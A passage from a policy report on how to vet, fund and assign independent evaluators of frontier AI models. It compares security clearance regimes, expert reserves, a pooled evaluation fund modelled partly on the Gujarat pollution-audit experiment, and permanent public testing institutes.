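Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their past addresses, jobs, finances, criminal record, drug use, and foreign travel and contacts. Investigators check the answers and, for a Top Secret clearance, also interview people who know the applicant, such as relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Adjudicators then read the file and decide whether the applicant is trustworthy. They are meant to weigh the whole person, but agencies differ in practice. O'Brien and colleagues report that illegal drug use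 in the year before an application often disqualifies the applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and state law permits it.

Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages for April to June 2026 of 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and 82 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret. But the decision, called adjudication, often takes longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs, citing figures an official presented to a committee on contractors' clearances, reports that Top Secret cases averaged 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, while Secret cases averaged 59 and 117 days.

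Older figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases, so they understate how long vetting takes. By that measure, the time to complete the whole process for high-risk cases fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still about twice the 75-day target. The improvement may not last, because the backlog of investigations grew from 101,000 to 121,000 in the following quarter. The figures are also not very reliable. According to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on the job site ClearedJobs.Net, the Government Accountability Office found that 36 of the 42 official timeliness statistics it sampled were inaccurate.

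Many people can start work sooner, after passing a preliminary check. Between April and June, these checks took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk cases and 24 days for high-risk ones. An interim clearance can also save several months. But O'Brien and colleagues found that some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. For example, an expert who isn't allowed to read a threat assessment can't do much to test a model against it.

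Transferring an already vetted person takes a day on average within the Department of War, but it can take weeks or months between agencies, even when the new job needs the same or a lower level of clearance. These delays matter more for a reserve than for ordinary staff, because reserve members might work for CAISI in March and Homeland Security in May. OPM would need agencies to agree in advance to accept one another's vetting decisions.

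People who are not US citizens can't get a clearance, although the government can sometimes grant them limited access to specific information. Immigrants make up a large share of the country's leading AI researchers, and many biologists and physicists at American universities are foreign. A reserve that required every member to hold a clearance would exclude all noncitizens, even from tests that involve nothing classified.

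### How Britain differs

The United Kingdom also has several levels of vetting, but it puts more weight on where applicants have lived. Most civil servants need only a baseline check of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record. The higher levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting for regular access to top secret material. Developed Vetting includes a detailed personal interview and a close review of the applicant's finances.

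Applicants normally need five years' residence in the UK for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but a foreign scientist who has worked in London for six years may well qualify for a Security Check. In the United States, the same scientist could not get a Secret clearance without becoming a citizen.

In its job advertisements, Britain's AI Security Institute has asked for the baseline security check, preferred applicants eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check, and required higher clearances only for particular roles. It can therefore employ foreign researchers to test frontier models and keep classified work for a smaller group. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the government's vetting service was missing its time targets for Developed Vetting.

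### Which evaluations need a clearance

Much evaluation work involves nothing classified.

| What the expert sees | Typical task | What the work requires |
|---|---|---|
| A public model | Writing legal questions, grading medical advice, setting a human baseline | Checks on qualifications and conflicts of interest |
| An unreleased model or trade secrets | Red-teaming before release, reading a developer's internal tests | A confidentiality agreement and secure access |
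| Hazardous biological or chemical knowledge | Judging whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work | Confidentiality, screening of the individual and controlled storage; a clearance only if some of the material is classified |
| Classified threat information or weapons designs | Comparing a model's answers with intelligence about a real group's plans | A clearance, a need to know and an approved facility |

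A contract can protect trade secrets. The METR staff member who worked inside Anthropic needed the company's permission to see its internal systems, and a government clearance would not have given METR any right to that access. Nor could a developer learn from a clearance whether an expert was likely to pass its secrets to a competitor, which is probably its biggest worry.

It is harder to decide what vetting hazardous knowledge requires. Much of what a virologist knows about making a pathogen more dangerous is unclassified and comes from journals and colleagues. SecureBio could therefore use freelancers for the ABC-Bench baseline. But a detailed set of correct answers, or a list of the points where a model gave real help, could be more dangerous than any single paper. Evaluators have good reason to screen the people who see such material and to keep it on systems the evaluators control.

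American rules on dangerous pathogens offer an option between a contract and a clearance. Before scientists may handle the most dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. The check is much narrower than a clearance investigation, and many foreign scientists can pass it. A pool could adopt something similar for experts who handle dangerous test results, although it would need legal authority to use the FBI's records.

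Evaluators have much less discretion with nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. An uncleared physicist therefore can't safely write a thorough test of a model's knowledge of bomb design. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, described a way to divide the work. NNSA specialists gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside classified systems, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter to spot dangerous conversations.

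This method limits how many people need clearances, but also what outsiders can verify. An independent physicist can measure how often the filter catches the listed warning signs but can't tell whether the agency left an important one off the list.

More evaluation may move into classified settings. The National Security Agency is taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, and its deputy director did not say which companies participate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). NSPM-11 also orders standard methods for testing AI in national security at the appropriate classification level. A cleared reserve could give these programmes some outside scrutiny. But people who have had access to secrets must submit related writing for government review before they publish it, so the reserve's experts, though independent of developers,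 would become dependent on the government.

### JASON and the reserves that stalled

Academics can hold security clearances for decades without becoming government employees, as members of JASON have done. The group began in 1960 with physicists working on secret defence problems and later added biologists, computer scientists and others. Members keep their university posts and typically meet for several weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. They have worked on subjects from submarine detection to nuclear testing, and in 2017 the group published an unclassified study of AI for the Pentagon.

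JASON also chooses its own members. In 2002 DARPA ended its contract after the group refused to admit people DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract again, and the NNSA stepped in to fund the group. JASON survived because more than one agency could fund it. An evaluation reserve funded entirely by OPM or Homeland Security would be more vulnerable to losing its funding, especially if its members reached an unwelcome conclusion about a model the government was already using.

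JASON has clear limits as a model for evaluation. It has only a few dozen members, who mostly write studies over the summer. They could review whether a biological test was sound, but they wouldn't have time to run one every time a developer released a model. Members choose their successors, which protects the group from political appointments but can also make it slow to admit people from unfamiliar fields.

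The American record on reserves is less encouraging. Siskind's (2026) Washington Examiner article, *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, compares the new plan with the rush to train and recruit scientists after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. More than one American reserve has stalled. Congress never created the digital corps proposed in 2021, so it recruited no one. The National Defense Executive Reserve got further and is more instructive.

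That reserve was a Cold War list of volunteers, mostly business executives, who would take government posts in a national emergency. O'Brien and colleagues summarise a 1983 government review that found few members, patchy recruitment and training, minimal funding and no sufficiently specific jobs for members. The government never called the members up, and the programme has been defunct since the end of the Cold War. Agencies had little reason to spend money and attention on people they might never use. A lack of legal authority does not explain the failure, since that authority still exists.

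### Emergencies and routine testing

The new reserve could fail in the same way if agencies use it only in a crisis. Agencies would pay for vetting, members would attend an exercise or two, and after a few quiet years both might lose interest. People can also lose their clearances during long gaps, since contractors generally need a new one if they have not had access to classified information for more than 24 months.

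Regular evaluation would give members something to do and need not take much time. The expert baseline for ABC-Bench took 175 hours, so ten biologists could have done it in a little over two working days each, far below the 130-day limit for special government employees. Members would learn how models fail and how to work together, and the government would learn which members were good at evaluation. This experience would make them much more useful in an emergency than a briefing alone would.

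Cost doesn't rule out a reserve either. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little over $1 million, before pay and administration. That is modest if they test models several times a year, though expensive if the government never calls them. Investigators may be scarcer than money, since they already have 121,000 cases to get through.

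The more fundamental problem is that NSPM-11 creates the reserve to support federal efforts, so METR, SecureBio or a European regulator could not call on its members unless a US agency agreed to share them. The reserve's purpose would also have to broaden, because an office that can activate people only for a national security problem could reasonably refuse to send a physician to check a chatbot's medical advice or a lawyer to grade the contracts it drafts.

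A sensible reserve would have many members without security clearances and a small group with them. Most members would sign confidentiality agreements and test public or unreleased models. Biologists and chemists who handled dangerous results would undergo extra screening, and only members who needed classified information would go through full clearance. The uncleared members could include foreign nationals. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could set up the reserve under existing hiring rules, provided the reserve does not require every member to hold a clearance and can call members for scheduled tests as well as emergencies.

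## A common fund that assigns and pays the evaluators

A reserve would make more experts available for a test, but the developer could still choose and pay the evaluator that runs it. With a common fund, a body that no developer controls would do both.

### Why leniency pays

An evaluator can go easy on a client without being corrupt. Suppose a small firm earns a third of its income from each of three developers. It could lose a third of that income by writing a harsh report, but would probably lose nothing by writing a mild one. So it picks the easier of two defensible tests, or describes an ambiguous result as reassuring. The firm hasn't lied, and an outsider would struggle to object to any single choice.

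Finance has two well-known cautionary examples. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues describe how securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, which investors then relied on. The article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions for consulting on top of its audit work. Andersen ignored signs of fraud.

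Stricter contracts solve part of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. A flat fee meets the last condition, but a developer that dislikes the report can hire someone else next year, so the evaluator's future income may still depend on its findings.

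If the fund took over only the choice of evaluator or only the payment, developers would keep some influence over evaluators. If the fund paid but the developer chose, evaluators would still compete to be chosen, and a reputation for leniency would help them. If the fund chose but the developer paid, the developer could haggle over the price or delay payment until the report improved.

### Three versions of the fund

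The simplest proposal for such a fund appeared in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading developers would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, then roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors, replace a developer's assessor after a set period, and give assessors a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

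Even $10 million would cover the expert fees for the ABC-Bench human baseline more than 1,400 times, so this fund would have plenty of money for domain experts. The formula for contributions is less convincing, because capital spending mostly reflects who is building data centres. A developer that rents its computing power could contribute little even if its models were the most capable on the market.

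The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers and fund their work with fees that developers opt in to paying. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of these decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This argument also counts against their proposal, because a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure when assigning auditors.

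Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and divide the work more strictly. One body would license IVOs, and a fund administrator with separate governance would assign and pay them. Companies that use AI in their own products would eventually contribute too.

| | Tech Policy Press | Federation of American Scientists | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading developers, perhaps with philanthropic help | Developers that opt in | Every company the law covers |
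| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who assigns the evaluator | An independent non-profit | A federal clearinghouse | A fund administrator, through an allocation committee |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify | The fund at first, later accreditation bodies | The clearinghouse | A separate licensing body |

### How the compulsory fund would work

A law would require companies to pay in advance and let the administrator pursue those that didn't. The fee would reflect the expected work, based on how many model families a company has, how much it changes them, what access the evaluator needs and how complex the assessment is. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate for different kinds of firms. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

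The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the planned evaluations and continued monitoring.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, incident response and reviews of disputed findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block its use.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** gives grants for training, skills tests and reusable methods.
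- **Public reporting** pays for combining results across evaluations and publishing them.
- **Administration and oversight** covers assignments, security, appeals and financial audits.

To bid for a job, an IVO would submit a pre-evaluation plan stating the question, the exact version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. Members of the allocation committee would serve fixed terms and stand aside when they had a conflict of interest. They would check each bid for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, and compare prices only among bids that passed. If several passed, the committee would use open rotation or a competition that did not favour previous winners.

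The plan would then govern the evaluation, and the IVO would have to document and justify any change. This would make it harder to quietly drop a test when early results are unfavorable.

The fund would pay the IVO in stages, for example after it collected the data, handed over evidence that others could inspect, and submitted the final assessment. The administrator would check that certified people had done the work and followed the plan, but would not see the findings. The IVO's pay would not depend on how many failures it found.

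That is a good defence against leniency and exaggeration, but it rewards following a plan more than being right. An evaluator who carefully followed a mediocre plan would earn the full fee. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by having the licensing body review completed work and letting the results influence future assignments.

### One evaluation, from fee to report

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a school tutor built on a frontier model. Suppose it teaches chemistry to 15-year-olds, and the law requires an independent evaluation because its users are children. The company pays its fee, and the administrator invites bids from IVOs licensed to evaluate AI in education.

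Three IVOs bid. The committee rejects one because nobody on its team has taught chemistry. The remaining two have good plans at similar prices, but one evaluated the company's previous product, so the committee chooses the other. The company may object to this choice if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not on the grounds that the evaluator has a reputation for strictness.

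The new evaluator wants to know whether the tutor explains chemistry correctly and whether pupils can get it to describe dangerous experiments. It asks for error records and a sample of pupils' conversations. The company hands over the records but, citing privacy, offers only summaries of the conversations. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the evaluator still lacks the evidence to answer a question, it reports that it could not answer it, so the company can't pass by withholding material.

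Chemistry teachers write exchanges based on pupils' common mistakes and grade the tutor's explanations. A laboratory-safety specialist tries to extract hazardous instructions. The company and the licensing body receive the full report, and the developer of the underlying model receives the findings about its model. Schools and parents get a public statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. If the company disputes a technical finding, the protected reserve pays for a second review by evaluators who had no part in the first.

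The teachers and the safety specialist are individuals, whereas the fund mainly deals with organisations. Under this proposal an IVO could be a single consultant, so in theory a teacher could bid alone. More often she would be a subcontractor to a firm that handled the contract, security and model access and remained accountable for the result. She might also sit on the allocation committee or help review a disputed finding.

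If the fund left recruitment to the winning firm, each bidder would have to recruit its own teachers or virologists before it knew whether it would win, and rival bidders might approach the same five people. A pool should solve this problem. The fund could keep a list of experts whose qualifications it had checked, pay for the list from its shared-methods account and let every winning bidder use it. If the fund also paid the experts directly, they would depend on neither the developer nor the evaluator for their fee.

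Certification would need adjusting too. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to renew their certificates periodically, and they cite a privacy credential that professionals renew every two years. That makes sense for people who design tests for a living, but a virologist who grades answers for two days a year might refuse to do it. The fund could require a certificate from whoever leads the evaluation and check only the virologist's qualifications and conflicts of interest.

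### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such a fund can change what evaluators report comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

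Everyone involved thought the old system's audit reports were unreliable, even though it had safeguards that would look respectable in a proposal for AI. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

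The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
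- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

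Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter (fine particles and droplets in the air), the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with fewer than one in five of the back-check readings.

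Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new scheme are unlikely to explain the difference. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

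The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit.

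Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, outside payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution jumped then in the plants under the new rules, although the researchers had not randomised the timing.

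The researchers financed the central pool with money they had raised for the study. The experiment therefore tested what happens when someone other than the plant pays the auditor, but not whether a levy on the plants could sustain the pool.

Gujarat later adopted part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, reports that random assignment and fixed fees began statewide in January 2015, three years after the regulator's leadership approved them. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays the fixed fee. But by 2019 the regulator had not introduced independent back-checks. Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme and kept their existing rules. Neither state had court-ordered audits to reform or an established group of auditors.

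India's national rules of 2025 also applied only part of the lesson. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment and a ban on auditors with ties to the project. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies may also hire auditors for their own compliance purposes, and the rules don't address the conflict of interest that comes from payment.

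### What carries over to AI

The separation of developer and evaluator carries over most directly to AI, because repeat business creates the same temptation in both fields. The fixed fee also carries over directly, provided that it covers the real cost of the work. Gujarat's old system failed despite rotation and the threat of losing a licence, so there is little reason to expect honest reports from an AI scheme that relies on those measures while developers still choose their evaluators.

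Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured much the same pollutants with standard procedures, but an AI evaluator that is good at testing a model's hacking skills may be useless at testing its knowledge of virology. A fund could draw lots among qualified bidders, but if only one evaluator qualified, the developer would know in advance which one it would get. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business. For work inside a developer, rotating evaluators every few years therefore seems better than drawing a new one for every model.

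Back-checks would be easier in one respect, because a developer can preserve a particular version of a model, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. A second team could then rerun an automated test on the same system. Expert judgments are harder to check because two virologists can read the same conversation and disagree in good faith about how much it would help someone make a weapon. A second expert could regrade a sample of answers without seeing the first grades. This would expose carelessness or persistent leniency, though a single disagreement wouldn't prove either.

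Paying evaluators for accuracy could backfire for the same reason. A bonus for agreeing with a second expert would give them a reason to guess the conventional answer, even when their own unusual answer was right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a safer way to measure skill by slipping unmarked test cases into evaluators' routine work. This works only for questions with well-established answers.

The number of potential customers also affects an evaluator's independence. An auditor who upset one textile plant in Gujarat had hundreds of others to work for. An AI evaluator who upsets one of the few frontier developers may lose access to important models, or the chance of a job there, even if the fund pays for all the evaluations. A common fund removes the direct financial tie, but it needs a legal right of access to address these other pressures.

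The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Dirty plants had good reason to expect punishment if an auditor reported honestly. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former head of Bihar's pollution control board, told Mongabay India that authorities still have to act on what auditors find. If no regulator can restrict a dangerous model, a fund may produce more accurate reports without making the model any safer.

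### Where the money should come from

**Taxes** would give the fund money that developers don't control. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, after commenters warned that auditors could become captured by the companies that hire them. But the public would be paying to check products from which developers profit, and a new government or a tight budget could end the programme. The government also uses these models, so it may not always welcome bad news about them.

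**A compulsory levy** charges the companies that create the risk and doesn't depend on their goodwill. The main American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. *Twenty Years, Forty %?* (Peirce, 2023) gives its 2024 budget as $385 million, paid by public companies and broker-dealers. That is far more than an AI fund would need at first. But the levy pays only for oversight, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Inspectors expected to find serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they had reviewed.

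A levy does not prevent political interference either. In 2025 the US Senate considered a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission and barred the commission from spending money on it, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5*. The board survived. Its new chair, appointed in early 2026, is a retired audit partner who spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the biggest firms the board inspects, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has complained that most of the staff who write the board's standards lack recent audit experience. An AI fund would probably be criticized both for ties to industry and for lack of recent experience, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked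 for developers.

Companies can also gain influence over a compulsory levy when lawmakers renew it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the industry negotiates with the regulator over performance targets each time. An AI levy without an expiry date would give developers fewer chances to bargain, but it would be harder to correct if lawmakers set it badly.

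**Voluntary industry money** can arrive sooner because it doesn't need a law. The nearest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports research on AI safety and evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, and the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the money. The institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) put the initial commitment at more than $10 million.

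The AI Safety Fund's first grants followed in November 2024 and its second round in December 2025, so each round took about 13 months. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers. A fund that assigned evaluators would have to approve them in advance and move much faster. The AI Safety Fund makes research grants and doesn't assign anyone to test a particular model, so its record can't show whether pooled money makes evaluators less lenient.

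A voluntary fund can easily lose its independent manager. Meridian, which managed this one, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has run the fund directly ever since. The developers' own association now controls the money, though that doesn't necessarily mean developers steer the grants. The proposal published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 cited Meridian's original role as a precedent. A new fund should name a successor to its manager in its founding documents and forbid the developers' association from taking over, even temporarily.

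Medical AI testing in the United States is another cautionary example. In December 2023 Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed in the medical journal JAMA a national network of health AI assurance laboratories, which would test medical AI as a shared service so that each hospital didn't have to do it alone. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems, Google and Microsoft, then drew up plans to certify such laboratories. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that big companies and their partners could judge smaller competitors. The coalition's draft rules would have made laboratories disclose their conflicts of interest, but a developer could still have chosen and paid its laboratory. In 2025 the Trump administration's health officials publicly distanced themselves from the coalition.

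The coalition had plenty of medical expertise, but much of it came from institutions with a stake in the results. Its membership alone gave critics enough to damage the plan, even without finding a biased test. Developers that help launch an AI assessment fund can expect the same suspicion, even if they never interfere.

**Philanthropy** is useful for starting an institution that has no customers yet. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. But donors can move on to other causes, and they sometimes have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, who contributed to the AI Safety Fund, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

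Donors and companies can make voluntary funding more dependable by giving up control of it in advance. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The money was meant to last six years, and the board members' contracts are with the trust, not Meta. But the board needs further payments from Meta to continue, so Meta regains influence as the money runs down.

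A levy that raises several years' costs in advance would be the best main source for a permanent fund. Some tax money could pay for the expert list and for tests that no developer wants. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry already jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, while separate committees oversee and review its research independently of both. An AI fund could copy this arrangement. Philanthropy could pay for the first experts and methods until the levy began.

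### Do opt-in fees leave developers in control?

A developer could threaten to leave an opt-in fund after a bad report. Evaluators would no longer depend on one client, but the fund might depend on keeping four or five developers. Its managers could then become lenient for fear of losing them, as evaluators do now with their clients.

Developers would still choose whether to join, but contracts could greatly limit their power after that. Developers could commit for five years, pay in advance and agree that the fund may test all their frontier models, so that they couldn't submit only the safest one. If a developer left early, it would lose the money it had paid, and the fund would announce the departure. The fund could also keep testing that developer's public models without the developer's help.

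They would also make joining less attractive, so developers would need something in return. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which promotes IVOs, expects companies to opt in for a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers verified companies some evidentiary help in civil lawsuits. Governments could also buy only from members, and insurers could charge members less. However, panellists quoted in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said that industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough and that investors were hesitant.

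Better incentives for evaluators still wouldn't make the developer with the most to hide take part. Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and failure to submit one could lead to closure, but about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit in each of the two years, much the same as before the experiment. Random assignment and outside payment improved the reports that auditors submitted but did not get more plants to file them.

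An opt-in fund is still worth starting if there is no compulsory one. It could establish fair prices, find out which evaluators do careful work and build the list of domain experts that a later fund would need. Its founders should write the rules so that a legislature can make the fees compulsory without redesigning the fund. Until then, the fund can offer reliable reports on the developers that join, and buyers should treat a developer's refusal to join as a reason for caution.

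## The case against a shared pool: permanent staff or evaluators hired by developers

A common fund that assigns evaluators is still a proposal, and two groups think the effort should go into other approaches. One wants permanent public teams that test models year-round. The other wants developers to keep hiring outside evaluators themselves, under stricter rules.

### Why some would hire a permanent team

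Evaluators learn many things that never reach a published report, such as which questions have leaked into training data, where a developer keeps its records, and which safeguard an earlier model nearly got past. A full-time team can use that knowledge when the next model arrives, whereas a chemist who comes in for three days takes most of it with her when she leaves. A full-time team can also run the same unpublished test on the old and new models to see what has changed, and can negotiate access once instead of for every test.

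*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. It proposes giving the work to organisations with a record of serving the public. For example, it suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with decades of experience in classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit specialising in civil and political rights. A list of part-time experts has no such record, and someone would still have to build an organisation to use it.

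### The American and British institutes

CAISI can't make a developer submit a model. It works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She doubts that CAISI is an independent evaluator, however rigorous its tests.

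Current public figures for CAISI's staff and budget are hard to find, which is a problem for proposals to rely on it. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CAISI has relied heavily on other agencies and the national laboratories for domain experts.

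Britain's AI Security Institute started earlier and grew faster. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It too has depended on developers' cooperation. The institute employs some specialists in chemistry and biology, but even with its larger staff it also works with the government's defence laboratory and commissions outside researchers. For tests it published in 2024, it used more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions written by experts.

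### The proposed National AI Laboratory

CAISI has to follow federal hiring rules, which slow recruitment and limit pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes to avoid these rules with a federally funded research and development centre. The government funds this kind of centre and sets its goals, but a university, non-profit or company runs it and employs the staff. The best-known example is probably the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where California Institute of Technology employees build Mars rovers for NASA.

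The new laboratory would work for the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department. It would study how to measure what AI models can do. It would also test new models regularly, look for security risks and respond quickly to surprises. Researchers could publish, which, according to the proposal, would attract people who would never join the civil service.

The small version of the proposal would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, a defence research centre with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

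To set up the laboratory, Commerce would have to show that no existing source meets the need and that the department knows enough to judge the laboratory's work. CAISI would therefore need to keep its own experts. Commerce would also need steady funding from Congress and an organisation to run the laboratory. Recent centres took about 18 months from the first announcement. At the average pace that Kalkar and colleagues cite, a leading developer would release about nine models in that time.

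The Federation of American Scientists also considers a cheaper option, a foundation that would raise private money and run fellowships for CAISI's parent body. It considers the foundation useful but too limited to provide large-scale technical capacity over many years. Supporters of permanent teams could raise the same objection to an expert pool.

The proposal mentions several complaints about research centres of this kind: that the Department of Energy micromanaged its centres, that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and that some centres drifted beyond their original mission. The laboratory's mission is a bigger worry for independence, because it would include both assessing the security of American AI products and promoting their adoption abroad. A finding that a leading American model was dangerous would make promoting American products harder.

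### Where permanent staff run short

The laboratory's proposed budget covers researchers, software developers, administrators, policy experts and computer staff. It has no separate line for biologists or physicians, although the laboratory would have to judge whether models reveal dangerous information about biological weapons.

A laboratory with a few dozen staff could hire some domain experts, but two in each of ten fields would take 20 posts, a large share of the total. Even if those fields included virology, toxicology, nuclear physics and medicine, the next worrying model might be unusually good at something else.

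Human baselines raise a different problem, because permanent staff can't stand in for a sample of the profession. A single full-time biologist could have worked all the hours for the ABC-Bench baseline in less than five weeks, but the baseline required attempts from many people. If she had helped to write the questions, she couldn't have answered them either. Permanent staff are still well placed to design a test, run it and remember what happened last time.

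Public teams also depend on the government that funds them. As Hatheway notes, industry sources told the New York Times that CAISI had been "sidelined", and a new administration could sideline any institute it disliked. A research centre with its own employees and a long contract would be harder to sideline, though it would still depend on a single funder.

### The case for letting developers hire

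A developer holds the model, the internal records and usually the computing power, so any evaluation that goes beyond the public product needs its help. The developer also knows before anyone else when a model will be ready, so it can sign a contract in advance and give the evaluator an early version without waiting for a committee to meet or an agency to finish its hiring paperwork.

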